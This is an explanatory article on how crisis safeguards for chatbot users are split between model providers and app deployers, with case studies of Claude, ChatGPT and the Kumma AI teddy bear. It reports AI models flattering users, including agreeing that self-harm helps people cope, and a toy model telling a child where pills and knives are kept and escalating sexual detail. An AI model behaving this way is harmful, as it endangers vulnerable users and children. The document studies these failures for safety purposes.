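# One AI Model for Casual and Crisis Users: Safeguards, Verification and Liability

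## One model in many products: who builds which safeguard

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training, and the company that trained it can use the same weights in many products. The company runs some of these products itself, as OpenAI runs ChatGPT. Many more belong to other firms, which pay to use the model over the internet and build their own products on it, such as a homework helper, a talking toy, a therapy app or a helpline. Products that use the same weights run the same model, but they may not protect their users equally well, because much of what keeps a conversation safe is outside the weights, and different companies build it.

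The difference matters most to crisis users, people whose life or safety is at risk during the conversation. They also use apps that weren't designed for them. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) observe that millions of people already turn to chatbots for emotional support, whether or not the chatbots were designed for it.

Two companies usually stand behind an app of this kind. The provider trains the model and offers it to others (European Union law uses "provider" in another sense). The deployer builds and runs an app on the provider's model. An app that mainly forwards users' messages to someone else's model, with its own instructions and interface, is called a wrapper. The deployer's software connects to the provider's model through a paid API (application programming interface). One company can be both provider and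 deployer. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models, sells API access to them, and runs its own public chat app, Claude.ai.

### The path of a message

Suppose a fifteen-year-old types "I can't do this any more" into a homework app that a small company has built on Claude. The message goes first to the company's own server. The company, as the deployer, controls everything up to this point, including who may open an account, whether anyone checks ages, and whether software screens the message before it goes further.

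The deployer's software then assembles the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the deployer has written and the student normally doesn't see. In a homework app, the deployer might use it to make the model act as a patient maths tutor and keep pupils on task. The earlier messages come next, or as many of them as the deployer chooses to send, followed by the new one. If the student wrote something alarming twenty messages ago and the software has trimmed the history to save money, the model produces its reply without that message.

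The package then passes through the API to the provider, which controls the next two steps. The provider may run classifiers on it. These are separate, usually smaller models that flag certain messages or replies so that other software can block or redirect them. The provider's main model then generates a reply. The reply returns to the deployer's server, where the deployer has final control over it. A bare wrapper shows the reply unchanged, but a deployer can also add a helpline number, withhold the reply or alert a member of staff.

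The student's sentence is ambiguous by itself and may be about quadratic equations. Saltz and Leibowicz separate explicit statements of suicidal thinking from implicit signals, which are harder to detect. They add that the strongest predictor of suicide is past behaviour, which most AI systems have no access to. The deployer may have some of the missing context, since it can know the student's age, school and earlier sessions, but the provider sees only what the deployer sends. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*, a help page for API customers, suggests that deployers assign an ID to each user. Deployers don't have to share these IDs with Anthropic, and the page asks them to scramble any they do share. As a result, the large provider that employs experts in suicide prevention does not know that the user is a child, and the small deployer that does know may have no such expertise.

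### What Claude.ai adds to Claude

Two kinds of safeguard protect crisis users. A trained safeguard is safe behaviour the model learned in training. It is present wherever the model runs, though a deployer's prompt or further training may weaken it. A product safeguard is one a company builds around the model in a particular product, such as a crisis banner, an age check or review by staff.

Claude.ai has both, and Anthropic described them in a December 2025 post on users' wellbeing. The trained part comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers. Anthropic decides which answers are appropriate using people's feedback on how Claude should act and data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. This training should lead the model to answer distress with care and point the person towards a helpline, a professional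 or a trusted friend. Our imaginary student benefits from it in the homework app, at least where the tutor's instructions do not conflict with it.

The remaining safeguards are part of Claude.ai, where a classifier scans conversations for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. In its published protocol on suicide and self-harm risk, Anthropic says this detection runs in its "consumer facing application" and also covers both users who want to help somebody else and fiction with suicide as a main theme. When the classifier flags a conversation, a banner appears with helplines for the user's region. The helplines come from ThroughLine, which keeps a directory of crisis services in more than 170 countries.

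Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that a separate detection system triggers the banner, independently of the model's reply, so a user whose distress the model has missed may still see a phone number. The banner also offers a short safety plan from the nonprofit Koko. If the user dismisses the banner, it stays hidden for about two hours.

All this only directs the user to a helpline. Anthropic does not send the conversation there, and the user has to make the call. Clinicians prefer a "warm handoff", in which one carer connects the patient directly to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which this worked better than electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. As of early 2026, they knew of no AI company that offered a direct transfer to human support in self-harm cases.

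Some outside evidence suggests that the Claude.ai protections work as Anthropic describes. Common Sense Media, a child-safety nonprofit, tested the Claude app and website using accounts for simulated users aged 13 to 17. When the testers signalled a crisis, Claude offered resources, including a way to call or text 988, the US crisis line, from within the product, and it did not drop the issue when they changed the subject. The test covered only Anthropic's own app and website, so a parent can't use it to judge a homework app built on the same model.

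Anthropic also writes a system prompt for Claude.ai and publishes a version of it, which includes a long section on wellbeing. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026), in the text dated 9 November, tells the model not to name methods of suicide even when helping someone plan for safety, not to promise that a helpline will keep a call confidential, and to withhold dangerous information from a person who has just mentioned distress. If a user shows signs of disordered eating, the model should give no precise figures on diet or exercise for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, so none of these instructions reach the homework app.

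| Protection | On Claude.ai | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Trained response to distress | Yes | Yes, though the deployer's prompt may weaken it |
| Anthropic's system prompt | Yes | No; the deployer writes its own |
| Self-harm classifier | Yes | Anthropic describes it only for its consumer app |
| Crisis banner with helplines and safety plan | Yes | No; the deployer must build one |
| Minimum age of 18, with flags for users who reveal they are younger | Yes | No; the deployer sets its own age limit, under Anthropic's extra rules for products that serve minors |
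| Classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes, with all recent frontier models |
| Anthropic's additional safety filters for developers | Does not apply | Free, but the deployer must ask for them |

A deployer could copy the published prompt, which would help. But Anthropic publishes only one version for each current model, the one used for some chats with web search turned off, and wrote it for a general assistant with adult users. Some of its advice is also debatable. In the November text, Anthropic tells Claude Opus 4.8 to avoid safety-assessment questions in a suspected crisis. Many hotlines use a method called QPR (question, persuade, refer), which begins by asking the person directly about thoughts of self-harm, so a company that runs a helpline bot might reasonably want the opposite instruction.

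### A fault that Anthropic fixed first in its own app

One fault in Claude Fable 5 shows how this division works in practice. Before releasing the model in June 2026, Anthropic's reviewers found that it was more likely than its predecessor to suggest substitute behaviours to people who wanted to hurt themselves. That advice is clinically contested, and research has not shown that it reduces the urge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, reports that the company changed the Claude.ai system prompt, which made the suggestions less frequent there, and encouraged developers on the API to apply "comparable safeguards". By September, according to its own system card, the next version, Fable 5.1, was less prone to the fault in its trained behaviour. For about three months, Claude.ai users had a fix that users of a wrapper on Fable 5 had only if their deployer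 had read the system card and written one.

The June model also sometimes agreed with users that self-harm is an effective way of coping, and Anthropic found that changes to the prompt did less to correct this than the first fault. The fault remained in September, when the company again amended the Claude.ai prompt and again reported partial success. Across all the longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% with no system prompt and in 94% with the Claude.ai prompt. Neither figure describes the homework app, because a real wrapper nearly always has its own prompt.

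The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, has closed its helpline. Anthropic's prompt for Claude.ai directs the model to another organisation, but the company warns in the June system card that the model on the API may still refer people to the old line. That warning is one sentence in a document of more than 300 pages, and a deployer that misses it may send sick people to a closed helpline.

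### What the provider leaves to the deployer

Anthropic's *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API* calls safety "a shared responsibility" and describes the company's business partners as a second line of defence. Its *Child safety guidance for developers* makes deployers responsible for suitable safeguards against child exploitation on their own services. Most of the advice in *API Safeguards Tools* is about misuse. Deployers are advised to keep records that link messages to users, warn or suspend people who break the rules, limit users to a fixed set of prompts, and have staff review flagged messages to remove repeat offenders. These measures are sensible against someone who wants to write malware, but a user in crisis is not an offender, and suspending someone's account because they wrote "I can't do this any more" would make matters worse.

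The provider could run its self-harm classifier for everyone, since it can include safeguards outside the weights with the API. Anthropic already deploys classifiers against chemical and biological misuse with all its recent frontier models. It also releases the same weights as Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for vetted partners, with different safeguards around each.

There are reasons to treat suicide differently from weapons. A weapons classifier can simply block the reply, but Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a person in crisis may itself be harmful. Anthropic also cannot display a banner in another company's product, and it cannot tell from a message alone whether that product is a toy or a training course for helpline volunteers. These are good arguments against automatic blocking, but much weaker ones against sending the deployer a flag with the reply and letting the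 deployer decide what to do with it.

OpenAI describes a similar "Help is available" message across its own products, including ChatGPT. Meta lets others download the weights of its Llama models, so a deployer can run them on its own machines without going through an API. Meta also offers Llama Guard, a classifier with a category for suicide and self-harm, but Saltz and Leibowicz write that developers may enable such protections "or not".

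### Three layers and a gap

Saltz and Leibowicz sort the work into layers. The model layer covers training and safety tests of the model itself. The product layer is what the user sees and interacts with, including how an app presents a helpline. The policy layer covers the rules and the people and software that enforce them, such as a reviewer who decides whether to escalate a conversation. The scheme is useful because each layer has its own staff and testing methods, but system prompts are harder to place. Anthropic's December post lists the Claude.ai prompt under "model behavior", next to training, which is reasonable for Claude.ai users because both shape what the model writes. For a deployer, the prompt should be grouped with the banner, because neither comes with the model.

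The primer grew out of a workshop in March 2026 that brought more than 50 people from AI companies, clinics and advocacy groups to OpenAI's New York office. Its authors left two things out of scope: external oversight, and products that third parties build on the companies' models. They reasoned that the big general-purpose chatbots have the most users and can change most quickly, which is a fair basis for a two-day meeting. They also acknowledged that many more products exist outside that boundary. The homework app is one of them, and it leaves four questions open:

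1. What should the provider fix for everyone, in the weights, and not only in its own app?
2. How much protection can a system prompt carry, given that some faults hardly respond to it?
3. What can a deployer verify? It relies on inherited safeguards, protections that it neither built nor trained, and it usually has no view of the model except through the API.
4. Who pays when a user comes to harm: the company that trained the model, the company that put it in front of a fifteen-year-old, or both?

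## ChatGPT: casual and crisis users in the provider's own product

OpenAI trains the GPT models, sells access to them through an API, and runs ChatGPT on them. It is both provider and deployer for ChatGPT, so it can avoid the homework app's problem, where one company employs the experts and another knows the user's age. It also holds the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, and has used them to estimate how many users of a general-purpose chatbot are in crisis in an ordinary week.

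### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (an abnormally elevated and driven state), and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, ChatGPT then had roughly 800 million weekly users, so about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

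To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe risky conversations and how the model should answer them. Outside experts reviewed the definitions, and OpenAI estimated how often matching conversations occur in ChatGPT's real traffic. Rare events are hard to count this way. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would make up a third of the 0.15%.

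The figure may also be an undercount, because it covers only explicit signs, and someone who types "I can't do this any more" would probably not count. OpenAI gives no error rates, so nobody outside the company can say which error is larger. In October 2025, it called the figures its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially as its methods and users changed.

If ChatGPT's rate applied to a casual app with 1,000,000 weekly users, 1,500 of them would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. A helpline with 2,000 weekly users, half of them in crisis, would have 1,000 crisis users. The casual app would have more, though hardly anyone would call it a crisis service. The numbers would be equal if the casual app had about 667,000 weekly users.

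At a rate of 0.15%, even a small app with 1,000 weekly users would have an average of 1.5 such people a week and about a 78% chance of having at least one (1 − 0.9985^1000).

This is a problem for any scheme that sorts apps into casual ones and crisis ones and asks only the second group to prepare. The label reflects the share of an app's users who are in crisis (one in two on the helpline, one in 667 in the casual app), but not how many there are. The share still affects what a deployer can do about them. A helpline can pay someone to read every conversation. A casual app that did the same would have to read the chats of 667 people to find one in crisis, invading the privacy of the other 666.

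The weak step in the arithmetic is applying ChatGPT's rate to another app. An app's rate depends on how many of its users are suicidal and how many of those would write about it to the app. A homework app may have a high share of suicidal users because its users are young. Saltz and Leibowicz cite the World Health Organization's finding that suicide is the third leading cause of death among people aged 15 to 29. But pupils may not confide in a maths tutor app. People disclose far more to a companion app, while a train-booking app may receive no such messages for months. At a third of ChatGPT's rate, our casual app has 500 crisis users a week, and at three times the rate it has 4,500. Both numbers are too large to ignore, so the case against sorting holds even if the rate is off by a factor of three, though not for every app.

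Crisis users are also harder to detect when they are a small share of all users. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of crisis users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (these numbers are invented). On the helpline it flags 900 people in crisis and 10 others, so nearly every flag is right. In the casual app it flags 1,350 people in crisis and 9,985 others, so about seven flags in eight are wrong. The deployer can reasonably show everyone flagged a phone number, but it cannot reasonably suspend their accounts or send the police to their homes.

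### Retraining the model

By the autumn of 2025 the parents of one teenager had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide. On 3 October the company replaced ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5 from 15 August, with one that it had retrained to recognise distress better. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts took part in this work. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, and others rated the answers of different models. OpenAI published these results three weeks later:

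| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Score on a hard automated test, previous GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Score on the same test, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Drop in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as clinicians judged them | 39% | 52% | 42% |
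| Estimated drop in unsatisfactory answers in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

The automated scores look the most impressive but need the most careful reading. OpenAI's software graded the answers against the company's own taxonomies. Each area was tested on more than 1,000 conversations, which OpenAI chose because models tended to fail on them. Most real conversations are easier, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that one suicidal user in eleven gets a bad answer. Even a low failure rate could still affect many people. If ChatGPT failed only one in a hundred of the 1.2 million people who show suicidal signs each week, that would be 12,000 people.

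Clinicians are better judges than software, but they disagreed with one another. When experts scored the same answer, they reached the same verdict in 71 to 77% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The updated model matched OpenAI's definition of a good answer more often than one expert matched another, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of answers. Still, a deployer should read "91% compliant" as compliance with OpenAI's definition. The clinicians also compared the new model with GPT-4o, which is older and easier to outperform than the August version of GPT-5.

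The 65% drop observed in real use matters most because it concerns actual users. For suicide and self-harm, however, OpenAI observed the drop as it introduced the new model together with additional safeguards, and it does not separate their effects. An unknown part of the improvement comes from the model itself, and only that part can carry over to other companies' apps.

OpenAI acknowledged in an earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its protections could break down in long conversations. It was also looking for ways to make the model respond properly when a user mentions suicide in one chat and then opens another. In October it reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations, again chosen for difficulty. These measures do not help when a wrapper has trimmed the alarming message from the history.

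### Two models in one chat window

In September 2025 OpenAI began to send some sensitive conversations from ChatGPT's default model to a different one, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). When its software detects signs of acute distress, a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking can take over. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and OpenAI found that GPT-5-thinking applied safety guidelines more consistently. By late October the company was also moving sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considered safer.

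ChatGPT can therefore serve casual and crisis users with different weights, which weakens the assumption that one model has to serve both, at least for a provider that has several models. A simple wrapper, by contrast, requests one model by name and uses it for every message. Its developer could add a router that detects distress with a classifier and switches to a second model, but would then have to test the classifier, the second model and the switch in mid-conversation. A three-person homework-app company is unlikely to do this unless the provider sells a ready-made router.

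A router also cannot make up for a bad default model, because the default model answers everyone until the router acts. The hypothetical classifier above catches 90% of crisis users, so 150 of the casual app's 1,500 would stay with the default model throughout. Many of them would presumably be people who only hint at their distress. OpenAI was therefore right to retrain the default model as well.

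Axios reported that OpenAI was also strengthening protections for teenagers and would let people add trusted contacts to the service. A friend may be a better first contact than a helpline for someone who would never phone a stranger. ChatGPT has parental controls, and OpenAI estimates whether users are likely to be under 18 from how they use ChatGPT. These estimates will sometimes be wrong, but the homework app's provider has no comparable information.

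### The crisis banner in ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public about symptoms and how urgently to seek care. Some of its users will be in danger, however common that is among ChatGPT users as a whole, so one would hope it has the company's best safeguards. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), researchers at its Icahn School of Medicine published the first independent safety test of the product in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February.

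*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes how Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the chatbot. They presented 60 cases written by clinicians, covering 21 areas of medicine, under 16 conditions each, which gave 960 answers. Three doctors independently rated the urgency of each case on a four-level scale from non-urgent to emergency, and the researchers compared the chatbot's advice with those ratings.

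ChatGPT Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency but badly on the least and most urgent ones. It overstated the urgency of 65% of the non-urgent cases and understated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reaction, Medical Economics reported. But it advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, when they should have gone straight to an emergency department.

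OpenAI designed the product to show a banner for the 988 crisis line when someone describes thoughts of self-harm. According to the study's abstract, which Medical Brief reprints, the banner appeared more often when the patient described no specific method than when the patient described one. Clinicians consider suicidal thoughts with a plan riskier than suicidal thoughts alone, so the banner was more likely to be missing when the risk was higher. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, called this failure "the most alarming" in an interview for Fox News' *ChatGPT could miss your serious medical emergency, new study suggests*.

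OpenAI had earlier said that its blocking missed some harmful content because the classifier underestimated the severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. But if the only problem were a threshold set too high, the mild cases should be missed first. In this test the banner failed more often in the more serious ones, so lowering the threshold may not fix the problem. The detector may have responded more to despairing language than to the practical details of a plan, but this is a guess.

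Because the study used invented patients and included ambiguous emergencies, its 52% figure is not the rate at which real users receive dangerous advice. The researchers also tested the product within weeks of its launch, and OpenAI has released several new models since. The reversed banner is still troubling, because the fault lay in a safeguard in OpenAI's own health product. A deployer that adds a similar banner should test whether it appears more reliably as the danger grows.

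### What an API customer gets

OpenAI reported its October 2025 results for ChatGPT and did not mention API customers. Whether a deployer gets the improvement from training depends on which model it uses. OpenAI already tested new models for suicide and self-harm before release, and it has added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to those standard tests. Deployers should therefore gain something by moving to newer models, but an app that stays on an older snapshot (a fixed, dated version of a model) keeps the older behaviour.

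The other measures are separate from the model's weights. OpenAI presents routing, trusted contacts, parental controls, break reminders and wider access to hotlines as parts of ChatGPT, and several of them depend on the user having an account. A parent who links a child's ChatGPT account gains no control over the homework app, even if both use the same model.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models ought to behave, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, notes that it covers the GPT models in both ChatGPT and the API. For a deployer, the Model Spec is the nearest thing to a list of inherited safeguards.

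### Fixed rules and defaults in the Model Spec

A model may receive conflicting instructions from OpenAI, the developer of an app and the user. OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority and trains the model to follow the one with more authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) divides the company's own guidance into hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, and defaults, which they can. The hard rules are few and mostly prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophes or direct physical harm, or breaking the law.

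Defaults come in two strengths. The model may depart from the weaker ones, such as tone, when the context suggests that the user would prefer something else. It should depart from the stronger ones, which include truthfulness and objectivity, only on an explicit instruction.

The developer of a wrapper might write a system prompt that tells the model to explain suicide methods to anyone who asks. A hard rule should block that instruction, because the answer could contribute directly to physical harm. The developer is free to tell the model to be brisk, because that only changes the tone. Much of what matters to a crisis user is harder to put in either category, such as whether the model responds to an indirect sign of distress or follows up with a second question. For example, "Discuss nothing but mathematics" is an innocent instruction that doesn't mention suicide, but a model that follows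 it to the letter will answer "I can't do this any more" with a hint about factorising.

In 2025 OpenAI revised the Spec to call for closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk, and the October 2026 version includes more on following the spirit of instructions as well as the letter. A maths tutor that pauses the lesson for a distressed child is surely following the spirit of the developer's instruction. Whether a given model does this under a given prompt has to be tested on actual wrappers.

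Agreeableness raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI lists its norms against flattery among the defaults, so a companion app may ask for a warmer and more agreeable character than ChatGPT's. This would do little harm to most users, but it could harm a user who is becoming manic, and the model would have to recognise when the permitted style had become dangerous. OpenAI itself misjudged how agreeable to make ChatGPT in spring 2025 and had to withdraw an overly flattering version of its model.

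OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that the latest revision reorganised the text around five values, including minimising harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. The Spec remains the only source of rules at the highest level, so deployers cannot add or remove any. But OpenAI's explanation of what these hard rules are for now puts a little less emphasis on physical harm and more on privacy and breaking the law. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad change, although most of the important elements remain. The change is at least odd for crisis users, because physical harm is the plainest reason for a fixed rule on suicide, and a user who plans to die may be breaking no law.

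The Spec also has extra protections for users under 18. OpenAI clarified the part about the model's relationships with teenagers in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The model can apply these protections only if something in the conversation or the system prompt shows that the user is a minor. In ChatGPT, OpenAI can supply its own estimate of the user's age, but the homework app's developer would have to pass on what it knows.

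"Cannot override" describes what OpenAI permits, and a model may still do otherwise. OpenAI acknowledges that the models in use do not fully match the Spec, partly because it usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of them. It also says that training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and can never cover every situation, and that a model that gave the right answers in training may have done so for the wrong reasons and fail somewhere new. A homework app in which one message in thousands is a cry for help is the sort of unusual situation that training may have missed. OpenAI had already warned in the 27 October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025) that the model's behaviour alone could not deal with every risk.

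### Strict limits and hard stops

The base rates make a good case for the provider setting one strict floor for every app. An app with a few thousand users will probably have someone in crisis in a given week, and its developer may have made no plans for that person. The model cannot adjust for this because, as OpenAI points out, it rarely has information about the user's full situation or the safeguards outside the model. A fixed rule protects users the developer didn't consider when writing the system prompt. It also takes away very little where the forbidden behaviour has no good use. For example, a homework tutor, a toy and a helpline bot are all just as useful if the model never explains to a suicidal person how to die.

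Strictness becomes a problem when it also determines whether the conversation may continue. A cautious company might want the model to end the chat whenever suicide comes up, or to repeat a hotline number and refuse everything else. The objection is that this abandons people, and Saltz and Leibowicz give reasons to take it seriously. Some people avoid hotlines because they fear involuntary detention in a psychiatric ward. Hotline staff who judge the danger to be imminent may call the police, which can itself endanger members of minorities at higher risk of police violence. Other people don't know that hotlines exist, and for them the number may be the most valuable part of the reply. So the model should give the number and continue to help.

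Hard stops also rely on predictions that clinicians can't make with confidence. Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. People can also move towards crisis and back within a single conversation, and if the software ends the chat at the first alarming sentence, nobody will find out which way the person was moving. In the casual app above, where seven flags in eight are false, hard stops would mostly cut off people who aren't in crisis, such as novelists, worried friends and students writing about *Hamlet*.

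A chatbot can do something more useful than ignore the danger or end the conversation. In the consultations before the Partnership on AI's workshop, one participant suggested that chatbots might act as gatekeepers. Gatekeepers are ordinary people with a little training in QPR who stay in the conversation but don't provide treatment.

OpenAI's own sample answers are closer to this than to a hard stop. In one from the October 2025 post, a frightened user believes that aircraft are inserting thoughts into their mind. The model plainly denies that any aircraft can do this but keeps the conversation open. It offers exercises to calm the panic, suggests contacting a doctor or a friend, gives the crisis line number, and asks what frightens the user most.

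The October 2026 Spec supports the same approach. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises minimising harm under the Spec as keeping to firm limits and weighing the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. It is quite foreseeable that a desperate person will feel rejected when the chat closes. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI asks the model not to decide privately what someone "really" wants, and to consider how they might respond given a chance to think more deliberately. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender may regret. Time to reconsider matters far more for a suicidal person, and a model can give them some by continuing to talk. Mowshowitz complains, fairly enough, that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with hard cases.

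Always ending an answer with an invitation to keep talking may increase emotional reliance, which OpenAI counts as a risk and puts at the same 0.15% of weekly users. A person in acute danger and a lonely person on their fortieth evening with the chatbot need answers that end differently, but the model may be unable to tell them apart from one conversation. ChatGPT can draw on memories of earlier chats, and a new part of OpenAI's Spec covers how the model should use them. In a wrapper, the model has only the history that the developer sends.

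The fixed part of the floor should therefore be narrow, barring only methods and encouragement, in every app. Referral to a helpline should be a default, because some deployers can do better. A crisis service with counsellors on duty should be free to replace the phone number with a direct transfer to one of them, but a toy company should not be free to remove the number without replacing it. Neither of OpenAI's two categories quite fits a rule that allows replacement but not removal, since developers may override defaults but not hard rules. OpenAI could instead write the condition into its usage policies, the terms that companies accept when they build on its models, but it would then have to check whether they comply.

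## The Kumma teddy bear: usage policies and their enforcement

FoloToy, a toy company based in Singapore, sells a $99 teddy bear called Kumma with a built-in microphone, speaker and internet connection. When a child speaks, FoloToy's software sends the words to a language model, and the speaker plays the reply. In 2025 the default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, so FoloToy was a deployer and had to accept OpenAI's usage policies, which required it to keep minors safe and not expose them to graphic sexual or violent content. OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but a toy company could build on the same models if it followed those rules.

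The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG) checked whether toy companies did. For its annual toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought Kumma and three other AI toys, one of which could not stay online long enough to test. They asked the remaining three about dangerous household objects and about sex, drugs and violence, in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

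In short exchanges the toys mostly avoided adult topics, but Kumma, running on GPT-4o, said where knives, pills, matches and plastic bags are usually kept, sometimes adding that the child should ask an adult. It did much worse in long conversations. When a researcher mentioned one sexual topic, the bear explained it in growing detail, introduced others that the researcher had not mentioned, and asked which sounded most fun. OpenAI had already admitted to this weakness in long conversations, which makes the model a poor fit for a toy that a child may talk to all afternoon.

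PIRG gives no failure rate. Because chatbots vary their answers, PIRG presents its transcripts as a sample, and it concedes that few children would ask about sex the way its researchers did. It was looking for content unfit for children, not for how a toy answers a child in distress. But while most children who ask where to find pills are only curious, a few are asking in an emergency.

The other two toys did better. Curio's talking rocket, Grok (no relation to xAI's model), refused most of the questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits in long conversations. Curio's privacy notice lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so the rocket may well have used an OpenAI model too. If it did, the difference between the rocket and Kumma came mainly from what each company had built around the model. The third toy, the Miko 3 robot, kept almost no history between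 prompts, so a conversation could not drift far. For a crisis user, that design has the same drawback as a trimmed history in the homework app.

### Which model was in the bear

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, and FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys while it carried out a safety audit. Sales resumed before the end of the month, after what the company called a "full week of rigorous review".

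Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI then restored FoloToy's access. *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that FoloToy's web portal, where owners choose a model for the bear, now listed two versions of GPT-5.1. Its author, Landymore, inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension, but neither company confirmed it. The news summary *AI teddy bear returns to sale as confusion grows* cites reports by AFP and the *South China Morning Post* that FoloToy's own site named Coze, a chatbot platform from the Chinese company ByteDance. Four months later, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked.

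| When | What happened | Model in Kumma |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 November 2025 | PIRG tests the bear | GPT-4o by default, or Mistral Large when a tester selected it |
| Mid-November 2025 | OpenAI suspends FoloToy, which halts sales | Unknown |
| Late November 2025 | Sales resume | Disputed: GPT-5.1 on the portal, Coze on the website |
| March 2026 | PIRG asks OpenAI about FoloToy | FoloToy claims GPT-5.1; OpenAI says access is still revoked |
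| November 2026 | PIRG publishes a retest, which the bear passes | Unclear |

Landymore mistakenly attributes the advice on finding knives and pills to a model from Mistral, a French provider. In PIRG's own report, that advice came from GPT-4o, the bear's default model, and Mistral Large supplied only a detailed explanation of how to light a match. OpenAI's model therefore produced most of the bad answers. Still, models from two unrelated companies gave unsuitable answers in the same bear, which suggests that FoloToy had added little protection of its own. Unlike some competitors, FoloToy did not claim on its website to have strong safeguards.

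PIRG found in December 2025 that Kumma no longer explained matches or sexual fetishes. The improvement lasted. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that PIRG tested seven toys for its next annual report and that Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long. FoloToy credits better content moderation and new safety rules, while Landymore suspects that the company mostly just replaced GPT-4o with a newer model. Which explanation is right matters to other toy companies, because they could switch to a better model easily but would have to build filters like FoloToy's themselves.

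Buyers can't settle the question either. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* describes a letter in which more than 100 organisations and experts complain that toy companies do not make clear which models they use or how they tested the toys.

### PIRG signs up as a developer

PIRG next tested the providers. For its March 2026 report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, PIRG researchers applied for developer access to models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic.

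Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that when PIRG applied for access, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what PIRG planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that simulated a talking teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

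PIRG tested only the sign-up stage. It did not sell its imaginary bear, so the test does not show whether a provider would have caught it later. Anthropic's question is also of little use unless somebody acts on the answer, and Landymore does not report what Anthropic did with it. Still, having the answer on record is somewhat useful. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote both PIRG reports, said that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who plans to make a product for children. Four of the five providers had not asked for the information needed to make such a list.

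NBC News's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG found more than two dozen toys advertised as running on leading AI models. The sellers of at least five said they used Google's Gemini, although Google forbids developers to use its AI in products intended for minors. Some sellers may not use the models they name, which a provider could check if it recorded what its customers were building.

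Google's rule is the strictest of the five as written, but those five toys suggest that a rule does little by itself. Meta bars children under 13 from its own chatbot, as OpenAI and xAI do, but it did not ask PIRG about the age of the bear's users.

### How OpenAI stopped reviewing apps

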